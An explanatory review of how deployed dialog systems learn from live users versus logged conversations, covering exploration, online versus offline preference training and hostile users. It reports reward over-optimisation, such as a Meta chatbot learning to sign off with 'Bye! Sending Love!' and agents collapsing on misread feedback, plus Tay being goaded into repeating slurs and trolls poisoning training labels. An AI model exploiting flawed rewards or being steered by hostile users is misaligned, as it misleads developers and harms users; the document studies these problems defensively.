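# Learning from live users or from logged conversations: the safety trade-offs in deployed dialog systems

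## What is the difference between learning live and learning from logs?

A dialog system is a program that talks with a person by text or voice. Most people now use one as a chatbot built on a language model, a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train these systems before release, largely on written text and the judgements of paid raters. After release, users' conversations with the system become another fairly good source of training data because they record what real users ask for and how they respond to the answers.

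A developer can train a dialog system on its conversations with users in two ways. In live learning, the current system talks to real users, and their reactions change it after a short delay. In learning from logs, the developer stores conversations and later trains a new version on that fixed set, without trying any new replies on users during training. Storing the conversations first leaves time to remove bad data and test the new version before release. Live learning leaves much less time for these checks, but it lets the system try replies that no user has seen and learn how users react.

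### A conversation as a learning problem

Most work on either method uses the framework of reinforcement learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) lay out the standard vocabulary in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the system is in a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r, a number for how well the action turned out. Its policy, π(a | s), gives each action a probability in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest average total reward.

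For dialog, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) treats the conversation history as the input x and the reply as the output y. The policy π(y | x) is the language model, and the user's reaction supplies the reward. Language is unusual in having so many possible actions. A translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and outputs 100 pieces long has 30,000 to the power of 100 possible outputs, nearly all of them gibberish.

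The parts are easier to see in an older system. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes NJFun, a telephone service from the early 2000s that suggested things to do in New Jersey. Its state was a small set of features of the call so far, such as the speech recogniser's confidence. Its actions included asking an open or a narrow question, and confirming what it had heard or moving on. Even this small design allowed 2^42 policies. In a sample call, someone asks for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning. NJFun confirms the town and the time of day, but not the wine tasting, and finds a winery. The reward came once, at the end of the call, and Singh and colleagues chose task completion as the measure to improve.

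A reward at the end has to count towards the turns that led to it. The usual device is a value for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The value of confirming the town now is the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over how callers tend to respond. The factor γ shrinks later rewards, but NJFun used γ = 1, which leaves them at full value. As Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, much of the work on language models ignores later states and treats each reply as a separate problem, called a contextual bandit. A reply that pleases the user now can then score well even if it causes trouble five turns later.

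The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player who pulls one lever learns what that lever pays and nothing about the others. Likewise, a chatbot's user judges only the reply on the screen, and Kreutzer and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect any other feedback from people using a product. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) contrast this with ordinary supervised learning in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. Once someone labels a photo "dog", that label can be used to grade every guess a program could have made. But a click on a sports article doesn't show whether the reader would have clicked on the politics article that the site left out, and collecting more clicks won't help if the site always leaves it out.

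The reward can come from different kinds of feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as ratings and corrections, from implicit feedback, which developers infer from behaviour such as rephrasing a question. Explicit feedback is clearer but very rare. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives similar proportions for a coding assistant: developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, whereas about two thirds of conversations contained a follow-up message whose tone a program could assess.

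*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts a scheme that sorts such follow-ups into praise, rephrasing, pointing out an error (with or without the correction) and asking for something the reply left out. These follow-ups have to be interpreted, and the interpretation can be wrong. Hong and colleagues note that even sharing a reply may mean either that the user liked it or that they want to complain about it.

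### Exploration and update speed

Live learning combines decisions about exploration and update speed, which a developer can make separately. Exploration means giving users replies that the system does not yet rate as best, to learn how good they are. Update speed is how soon one user's reaction changes the model that replies to the next user.

The system that Agarwal and colleagues built for the MSN news homepage had a separate setting for each. With a probability of 33% it picked the top article at random from the editors' list; otherwise it showed the one its current model preferred. It also put out a new model every five minutes. Nothing ties the 33% to the five minutes. MSN could have kept the random picks and retrained once a year, or retrained every five minutes with no random picks at all. The same two settings give four combinations for a dialog system:

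| | Reactions change the model within minutes or hours | Reactions change the model much later, in one offline retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Users receive some untested replies** | The MSN design of Agarwal and colleagues, carried over to replies | NJFun, where Singh and colleagues logged random choices and then retrained once |
| **Users receive only the reply currently believed best** | A chatbot that always gives its top reply and updates on each rating | The usual production system that Kreutzer and colleagues describe, with a log for later training |

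Learning without exploration avoids using people as test subjects, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that a system that never explores will reinforce its own biased decisions. Fast updates presumably make this happen sooner. NJFun explored, but without fast updates. It chose at random only where several actions made sense, because every caller still needed a working service. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, production systems mostly avoid even this limited exploration and show the most likely output to spare users inferior ones. Their logs therefore have poor coverage, meaning that they hold few of the replies a better policy would give.

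For a language model, exploring is hard to distinguish from not exploring. Chatbots commonly draw each reply at random from the policy's probabilities, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers even if nobody intended an experiment. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, relies on this same randomness to make a small agent explore.

Update speed is a matter of degree too. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by the number of batches, K, in which the data arrive. When K = 1, the learner has a single fixed dataset. At the other extreme, it adjusts after every data point. Repeated batch learning falls in between, with developers deploying a system, logging its conversations, retraining it offline, testing it and deploying it again. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric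 dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, went through this cycle once. They hosted chatbots for live conversation, logged the feedback, trained offline to avoid "the risk of humans teaching it harmful chat behaviors", and tested the result with 80 users.

In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) counted how many different policies an algorithm deploys to collect data. On simulated robots, a standard online algorithm used half a million to a million, while theirs needed five to ten. They list dialog agents among the applications where each new deployment carries a cost or risk, and they want someone to validate every policy before it is deployed, which is feasible for ten policies but not for a million.

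Johnson and colleagues also prove that, for some problems with long-term rewards, no fixed number of batches allows efficient learning as the number of features d grows. The number required rises at least as fast as log log d, which grows very slowly (it is below 3 for a million features), so the theorem gives little reason to avoid working in a few batches. But it is only a lower bound, so it doesn't show that a few batches are enough.

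### Three meanings of "online"

The literature contrasts "online" with "offline" learning constantly, and "online" has at least three meanings there.

Some systems learn from live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, updates the model, runs tests and releases the result as often as every five hours. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a similar research system that updates personal agents from their users' corrections and repeated requests.

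In much research on language models, "online" means that the current model writes new replies during training and a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a reply, scores them. No user reads these replies. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model answer opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the answers with an existing reward model. Their "offline" run used answers the model had written before training began, while their "online" run generated new ones after every training step. The online version won 83.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test judged by another language model, against 53.2% for the offline version.

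Both runs used stored prompts and the same reward model, so that gap doesn't justify experimenting on users. Tang and colleagues likewise stress that the online and offline methods in their own comparison start from one set of stored human preferences and differ only in where the replies come from.

Lastly, "online" can simply mean deployed. An "online test" compares versions of a product on real users, however those versions were trained. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, combines logged data with two senses of "online". The team started from logged conversations in which users had put a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, had a language model write several candidate replies to each prompt, and trained it on the candidates that scored well. Then they ran an A/B test, which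 assigns users at random to different versions, and the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. The training was online only in the reward-model sense, and the A/B test was online only in the sense that the versions were deployed.

Evidence about spoken dialog systems that explore, hostile users, and systems retrained every few hours is about learning from live users. Comparisons of online and offline preference training are about scoring by a reward model. A/B tests measure a deployed system but don't show how it learned.

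Data are on-policy when the model being trained produced the replies, and off-policy when another model or an older version did. A rating of a reply from today's model therefore becomes off-policy once the model is updated. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use a training method for code suggestions that needs on-policy data. Each update makes the old data stale, so they must release the new model to users before training again, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Many off-policy algorithms keep their old data but also collect new data throughout training, as Matsushima and colleagues point out, so off-policy training is not always offline.

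A reward model is trustworthy mainly on replies like those it learned from, which gives developers a reason to limit how far training moves the policy. The common tool is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the trained policy π with a reference model:

KL = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose the reference model ends a chat with a plain goodbye 99% of the time and with effusive affection 1% of the time. A trained model that does each half the time has a divergence of about 1.6 (using natural logarithms), and the developer subtracts some multiple of that divergence from the trained model's reward.

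### Three harms

Exploration has the largest effect on the risk of showing users a bad reply, because the more untested replies a system tries, the more people get a poor one. Random picks did little harm to MSN's readers because editors had already chosen every article on the list. A chatbot that composes its replies has no list of approved replies to pick from. Update speed has a smaller effect. A system that updates within hours can drop a failing reply within hours, but each new version has had less testing.

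Hostile users can train a system to behave badly, and the risk depends mainly on how quickly the system updates. Kreutzer and colleagues consider it too risky to update a production system directly on user feedback, because some of it will be adversarial, and cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Exploration matters little here, because users can prompt a bad reply themselves and then reward it. Learning from logs leaves time to check the data before training, but this helps only if someone does so. Han and colleagues tried filtering out logged examples that taught the reward model to penalise proper refusals, but saw only marginal gains. They left adversarial examples in and relied on a separate safety reward instead.

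Well-meaning users can reward the wrong behavior, and neither slow updates nor a ban on exploration removes this harm. Han and colleagues found that giving too much weight to users' heart reactions could produce a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", even though the project, at Meta, learned from logs and used a KL penalty and a safety reward.

Polite users can do similar damage. Kongsilp retrained small agents every night on simulated users' reactions. In one experiment, the program that interpreted those reactions counted it as a success when users politely gave up, and three of five agents collapsed after the first night's training. In another, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done its job. The program interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it passed on were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. A filter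 for hostile users would not have removed those lessons. Slower updates would have left time to check them against what the agent had actually done, but that check requires a record of the outcome besides the customer's word.

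## What does a chatbot gain by exploring in live conversation?

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers "Where is my parcel?" with a link to the tracking page, which resolves the question for 60% of customers. Asking for the order number and looking up the parcel would resolve it for 80%, but the bot has never tried that. After 10,000 conversations, the developer knows the link's success rate to within about one percentage point but knows nothing about the other reply. The log would look the same if asking for the order number worked for only 20% of customers, so the developer can find out whether it works better than the link only if the bot explores by trying it with some customers.

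### Ways of exploring

The simplest method, ε-greedy, gives the reply with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and picks any reply at random with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and there are two replies, about 50 of the next 1,000 customers will get the untried one. If that reply works for 80% of them, the bot will see about 40 successes, enough to show that the new reply beats the link. If it works for only 20%, the bot will fail about 20 customers whom the link would have helped, and it will keep failing customers at the same rate because ε doesn't fall by itself as the evidence comes in.

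Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011), in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, thought random exploration was a poor way to treat real customers, since it can select an action that the system has already estimated to be bad. They used a method now usually called Thompson sampling. The system keeps a range of plausible values for each reply, draws one value at random from each range, and gives the reply with the highest draw. The probability of giving each reply is therefore about equal to its estimated probability of being the best.

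In the parcel example, if every success rate from 0 to 100% is assumed equally likely for the new reply, Thompson sampling first tries it on about 40% of customers, because 40% of that range lies above the link's 60%. If two of the first ten attempts succeed, the share of customers who get the new reply drops to about 0.6%. If eight succeed, it rises to about 88%. Thompson sampling phases out a bad reply quickly, but it can give that reply to more of the first few customers than ε-greedy would.

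For their telephone system, Gašić and colleagues got the ranges from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the value of each action in each state and how uncertain that estimate is. It also applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so it needs much less data. A follow-up paper, *On-line policy optimisation of Bayesian spoken dialogue systems via human interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013), reports that the model's uncertainty shrank too fast, so with simulated callers the system learned quickly and then got stuck on a mediocre policy. Tripling the spread of the ranges during training fixed this.

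Language models do some exploration without any added method, because their ordinary sampling is random. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) collected feedback on replies for which a model drew each word piece from the five most likely candidates. If the model had always taken the most likely one, it would have written the same reply to a given prompt every time, and a judge would have had nothing to compare.

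But these probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a text, not how uncertain anyone is about the text's value. If the model gives a reply a probability of one in a million, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100,000 conversations, however useful it would be to try. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that training on preferences between a model's own replies is limited by what the model produces, so it mostly reshapes existing behavior. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's output less varied. The team partly made up for this by giving its raters several versions of the model at once.

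Asghari and colleagues also tested a more deliberate way of choosing which replies to compare. Their model writes sixteen replies to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then predict which of any two replies a person would prefer, and the system requests a judgement on the pair where those predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The method picked "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison. It ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and a choice between those two would have taught it almost nothing.

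### Experiments with callers

NJFun, a telephone guide to New Jersey, chose actions at random only in states where more than one action made sense. Singh and colleagues identified 42 such states, with two actions in each, and worded the prompts so that any sequence of choices would be coherent to a caller.

For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to complete assigned tasks, such as finding a museum for a rainy afternoon in Morristown. The system's choices were random, so the data were spread evenly, with 155 calls beginning with a request to name an activity and 156 with "How may I help you?". Singh and colleagues then computed the best policy from these calls and tried it on 21 other employees, who made 124 calls.

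The share of calls in which NJFun searched for exactly the right activity, place and time rose from 52% to 64%. This gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the gain was significant on a version of the measure that gave partial credit. The improvement came from callers with some practice. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on each person's third to sixth tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, a drop that could be due to chance. Callers' own ratings of the service did not improve.

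The resulting policy was sensible. The system opened with a general question, asked a narrower one if that failed, and confirmed the caller's answer mainly when the speech recogniser had low confidence. The threshold for confirming varied with the kind of information and how the call had gone so far, and it would be hard to set so many thresholds by hand.

But the 52% is the success rate of choosing at random, a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues also compared their policy with five standard designs without running any of them. For each design, they averaged the results of the training calls in which all the random choices happened to match it. The learned policy beat four of the designs, with differences at or near the usual level of significance. The fifth design, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, was the most like the learned policy, and there was no clear difference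 between their results. Each average rested on only 5 to 15 calls, so the experiment is better evidence that exploration finds a good policy efficiently than that it beats a good designer.

Gašić and colleagues went much further in their 2011 experiment. Their system gave information on about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. It began by choosing at random among eleven basic actions and updated its policy after every call. The callers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each caller had an assigned task and, at the end of the call, pressed 1 if they thought they had completed it and 0 if not. The system gained 20 points for a success and lost one for each turn.

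The system served early callers poorly. On 29 May, one caller asked for a pub with a television and then asked twice whether it allowed children. The system answered the first question about children with the pub's phone number, and near the end of the call it said the caller was looking for a French restaurant. By 4 June, it could find a pub that had a television and allowed children, and give its address and phone number when asked.

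When a policy kept choosing at random, 36% of callers said they were satisfied. After 680 calls, the learning system was statistically indistinguishable from a policy fully trained on a simulated caller. Developers had built simulators because conventional methods needed about 100,000 dialogs to train a system of this kind, far too many to collect from people.

The experiment continued for 24 days, with 252 callers making 2,960 calls, and the longer run revealed a problem with the reward. Around call 1,500, callers' ratings began to diverge from whether they had received the information in their task. Callers rated 26% of the random policy's failed calls as successes, compared with 68% for the simulator-trained policy. Gašić and colleagues suggest that failure is much harder to spot when a system behaves sensibly than when it behaves erratically. If so, users' approval becomes a less reliable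 reward as the system improves, even when no users are hostile.

In simulation, wrong rewards in 30% of dialogs harmed learning far more than misheard speech at error rates of up to 50%. For the 2013 follow-up, the team therefore used a call for training only if the caller's verdict agreed with a check against the assigned task, which left 1,081 of 1,274 calls. A policy trained on about 1,000 calls succeeded in 96.8% of its test calls. Two policies trained on simulated callers succeeded in 93.5% and 91.2%. The one with ten times as much simulated practice did worse, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the simulator.

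This is fairly good evidence that a system learns things from real people that it doesn't learn from a simulator. But Gašić and colleagues could check the callers' verdicts only because they had assigned the tasks and knew what each caller was supposed to find. The developer of a public chatbot rarely knows what a user is looking for.

### Fresh replies against stored replies

Later comparisons of fresh with stored replies usually start from the one that Tang and colleagues ran on language models at Google DeepMind. They trained the same models with the same loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

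loss = ( log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − β/2 )²

Here y_w is the better of two replies to the prompt x, y_l is the worse one, and π_ref is the model before this training. The loss is lowest when training has raised the probability of the better reply, relative to the worse one, by a set margin.

The offline version took both replies from a fixed dataset. In the online version, the current model wrote both replies, and a preference model trained on that dataset picked the better one. No live users took part. A larger model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judges, labelling the dataset at the start and grading the trained models at the end.

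Tang and colleagues used four datasets, covering summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and side-by-side votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. For each one, they plotted the trained model's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither method could look better just by moving further from that model. Both curves rose and then fell, because a model trained too long on an imperfect measure of quality begins to exploit the measure's flaws. The online curve was generally higher at the same divergence and had the higher peak on all four datasets, with the clearest lead on summaries and helpful answers.

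An online run includes many replies that the fixed dataset lacks, but this wider coverage alone can't explain the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues saved every pair of replies from an online run, with the verdicts. Training a new model on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run. When they shuffled the pairs first, the new model had the same coverage but did little better than ordinary offline training. The order therefore matters too, presumably because a model learns most from replies that it is likely to write at that point in training.

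However, the shuffled pairs nearly closed the gap on the Chatbot Arena data, and also when the models were trained with a simpler loss that just imitates the better reply. As the models grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data caught up on two of the three datasets tested, so the finding may be weaker for today's far larger models.

Two other results are somewhat reassuring for a developer who retrains in batches. Shuffling the data a little did no harm, so the replies don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. Offline training worked best when at least one reply in each pair came from the model about to be trained. Replies from a much better model, the final one from an online run, hardly helped. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline method whose dataset is refreshed repeatedly is in effect an online one.

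Ordinary preference datasets fall short of that ideal. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from a public dataset and compared the stored replies with replies from the models about to be trained. The models gave their own replies a higher probability than the stored ones in 84% to 96% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) confirmed the gap in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and found it puzzling, because a reward model trained on stored preferences can't contain more information about people than those preferences do, and having it score new replies adds none. They proved that online and offline training lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. Yet when they trained summarisation models using the same data and settings for both methods, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

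Swamy and colleagues suggest that online training does better because a summary is easier to judge than to write. A reward model can learn to judge well from a limited number of human preferences, then guide the search for a policy that writes well. If this is right, the gap should close when writing is no harder than judging, so they set up two such cases. With two-word summaries, the online advantage shrank to about one point. It disappeared when the score counted how many words of a reference summary appeared in the right order. Applying that measure takes as much knowledge as writing a summary that scores well on it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that online training does better because it has more data. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than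 against the others.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that if the batches are large enough, each update produces a policy whose own replies cover the best policy better. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A learner that only has samples from the first policy improves more slowly. This is compatible with the shuffling experiment, because the proof depends on how well the current policy covers the best policy at each step, and shuffling the pool removes that sequence.

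Training a chatbot on newly generated replies doesn't always work better than training it on a fixed set. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, scored replies with an external reward model. Offline training gained about 0.6 over the baseline within 200 steps and kept that gain, while online training was more erratic and stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model keeps producing replies that the reward model overrates. Offline training avoids this loop because the reward model labels the data only once.

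Fresh replies therefore seem to help when the reward model is accurate and judging a reply is easier than writing one. That presumably holds more for the tone of a chatbot's answer than for the soundness of its legal advice.

### Fresh human reactions

None of this requires a user. To measure what new human reactions add, an experiment must have the model write fresh replies in both arms but collect new human judgements in only one.

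*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two assistants whose reward models were each trained on about 44,000 human comparisons of replies. For the first assistant, the Anthropic team used only comparisons of replies from its early models. For the second, it replaced two thirds of these with newer comparisons, half of them of replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several and half of replies from assistants that had already been through reinforcement learning. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The team's explanation is that the early comparisons contain few excellent replies, so a reward model trained on them can't rank such replies well.

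An older result suggests that the gain depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had paid labelers judge the current model's output during training, and retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set of labels. The new labels were important for summarisation but made little difference to simpler style tasks.

The largest estimate of the benefit comes from Asghari and colleagues. They compared four schedules for collecting up to 200,000 preference judgements on replies from a model with 9 billion parameters. One schedule collected all the judgements on the starting model's replies. Another retrained the model from scratch after every 25,600 judgements, for about eight rounds of batch learning. The other two updated the model after every 64 judgements, one using random pairs of replies and the other using the pairs that the hundred small networks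 disagreed about.

All three schedules with fresh judgements beat the first. The last did best, and with fewer than 20,000 judgements it matched what the first achieved with 200,000. The paper's thousandfold saving is an extrapolation to a million judgements. Earlier methods that updated constantly improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

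In this experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human judgements and also graded the results. The tenfold saving therefore shows how much faster a system can learn the preferences of a fixed, consistent judge, whereas the Cambridge callers were neither fixed nor consistent. The schedules also differed in more than timing, since only the two fastest used the added constant.

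Researchers have often measured the value of fresh replies, nearly always with a model as the judge. They have measured the value of fresh human judgements less often, and those judgements came from paid labelers, crowdworkers and callers with assigned tasks. None of these experiments compared a modern chatbot that explores while talking to its ordinary users with the same chatbot retrained on its logs. Companies such as Cursor do retrain on users' live reactions, but they rarely have a matched version of the product that learned without those reactions. Until someone runs that comparison, the case for exploring on the public has to depend on what users can reveal that paid raters can't, such as whether advice worked when they tried it. A developer who only needs opinions on new replies can pay raters for them before release.

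## What happens when hostile users supply the training data?

The usual warning against live learning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. There is little evidence that hostile users had trained Tay to do this, although many writers say they had.

### Did Tay learn from its users?

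Microsoft designed the chatbot Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Fortune (2016), the company expected at launch that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and planned to record conversations so that Tay could tailor its speech to specific people. Users began goading it within hours. Some discovered that Tay would repeat a message on command and made it repeat slurs. Tay signed off shortly after midnight, after about 16 hours online. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test and soon had to withdraw it again.

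Microsoft's explanations varied. In a statement on 24 March, the company wrote: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). In another, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, it blamed a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". The fullest account, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), was published on 25 March. It describes filtering, user studies and stress tests before the launch, and attributes the tweets to a coordinated attack on an unnamed "vulnerability". It doesn't say that Tay had learned the abuse from the attackers.

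Repeating a message on command takes no learning, but some of Tay's offensive replies were not repetitions. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. It may have picked this up from that day's users or from the public text that Microsoft had used to train it before the launch. The plan to tailor Tay's speech doesn't settle which, because a system can store notes about one person without changing how it talks to anyone else. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had "learned".

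Other writers have been less careful to separate what Tay learned from what it repeated. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, wrote that Tay soon "learned" to say offensive things without any goading, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) still presents it as a case of poisoned training data. The distinction matters to developers because, if Tay was mostly repeating what people typed, storing the conversations and retraining a month later would have prevented few of the offensive tweets, whereas a check on outgoing messages could have stopped them.

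Bot or Not?, a 2014 game by Anthony Garvan, is a clearer case of a program learning from hostile users. Players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a bot, and the bot learned from its earlier conversations. NDTV reports Garvan's account of how it went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit, though this is one developer's recollection rather than a measurement.

### The users of BlenderBot 3

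Meta collected much better data in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that adults in the United States could talk to on a public website. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe it as an agent that "continually" learns, but add in a footnote that training happens in large batches and that "the model is not updated online", so this was repeated batch learning. A safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, checked both the users' messages and the bot's replies. If either failed, the bot changed the subject. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down.

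Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that the public deployment of Meta's chatbot produced over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They estimate that about 30% of participants tried to trick the bot or sent it toxic messages. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. The figure also depends on publicity. Users who came through a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less hostile than those who came after the launch, when the bot was in the news and many people wanted to argue about politics or Meta.

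Xu and colleagues then had three crowdworkers rate each message in a sample. The crowdworkers found 0.6% of the bot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones, where they found 23% of the users' own messages inappropriate. The bot's rates are low, but it wrote about 2.8 million replies in the three and a half months analysed. At the overall rate of 1.1%, about 30,000 of these were inappropriate, even with the safety classifier running.

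Users' complaints would have found few of them. Users flagged 2,272 replies as inappropriate, and crowdworkers rated 45.8% of these as good. The flag therefore picked out at most about 1,200 of the 30,000, or 4%. Other kinds of feedback were also only loosely related to the crowdworkers' verdicts:

| User's reaction to a reply | Rated good by crowdworkers, standard conversations | Rated good by crowdworkers, adversarial conversations |
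|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Flagged as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Flagged as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Flagged as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |

Sabotage can't explain most of this disagreement, because the disagreement was nearly as large in standard conversations as in adversarial ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from adversarial users may be genuine. People differ about what is rude and what makes sense, and a crowdworker who reads a stranger's conversation is not always a better judge than the person who took part in it. The conversations also contain feedback beyond the button clicks, and other researchers have since looked for implicit signals in them.

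### Telling helpful users from trolls

Some users lie, and the Meta team wanted to find them before training. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways of doing this on a small problem with known answers. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 examples from simulated users who each labelled about ten. Half the users were "helpers" who always gave the correct label, and half were "trolls" who gave the wrong one 80% of the time. With this mix, the classifier's error rate was 31%, compared with 4% when every user was a helper.

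Their best filter splits the examples into several parts. For each part, it trains a classifier on the others and uses it to predict the labels in that part. It then drops all the data from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, and only the individual labels that disagree from the remaining users. The final classifier trains on what is left.

Looking at a user's whole record helps because the predictions are unreliable. If 31% of them are wrong, they will conflict with about three of every ten labels from a helper and about six of every ten from a troll. One conflict is therefore weak evidence against a user, but six out of ten is a good reason for suspicion.

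This filter reduced the error rate to 12%. Judging each label separately reduced it to 19%, and removing whole users without checking anyone else's labels reduced it to 23%. Removing exactly the trolls' data, which is possible only in a simulation, reduced it to 8%. Only 54% of the examples the filter removed were ones it was meant to catch. But losing good examples did little harm. When all the users were helpers, filtering raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

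No method worked against one kind of troll, the "gaslight troll", who submits only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and labels them all safe. When half the users were gaslight trolls, ordinary training had an error rate of 21%, and every method that removed or relabelled examples did worse, with error rates between 28% and 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nobody had supplied correct labels for such messages, so the cross-checking classifiers had never learned to recognise them. They consider this kind of troll realistic.

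Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. A method that considered a user's other messages was better at finding low-quality messages than one that judged each message alone. However, these users had not labelled anything, so the test covered low-quality messages but not dishonest feedback.

### Training BlenderBot 3x

Meta used the conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, starting with a reward model that rates replies as good or bad. Xu and colleagues tested several versions of this model on replies that three annotators had rated the same way. A version trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users was right 80.7% of the time. Filtering out suspicious users, with a method from Ju and colleagues, raised this to 82.0%. A version trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and combining those labels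 with the filtered user feedback gave 89.2%. The test somewhat favours the crowdworker labels, because the same kind of annotators supplied the correct answers. Even so, using crowdworker labels improved accuracy far more than filtering out suspicious users did.

The reward model then labelled the bot's logged replies as good or bad, including the great majority that no user had rated. The team trained the language model to imitate the good replies and applied a method called the Cringe loss to the bad ones. If a bad reply is "You are stupid", the method reaches the word "stupid" and draws one of the model's other likely next words, perhaps "funny". It then makes "funny" more probable relative to "stupid". Unlike a simple penalty, this gives the model a word to use instead.

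In trials on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, the Cringe loss added little. By the reward model's own scoring, 83.3% of replies were good before this training. Imitating the good replies raised that share to 90.3%. Adding the Cringe loss on the bad ones raised it only to 90.4%, although the replies also became somewhat more similar to ones written by experts. A second round, in which the model wrote new replies for the reward model to label, raised the share to 94.5%. By contrast, training the model to imitate the users' own messages reduced it to 79.0%.

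The team trained the full-sized model in three rounds. It kept only labels to which the reward model assigned more than 80% confidence, and discarded positive examples from users whose conversations had contained unsafe examples. Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies as good, and that share rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% over the three rounds. When Meta put BlenderBot 3x on the public website, users liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

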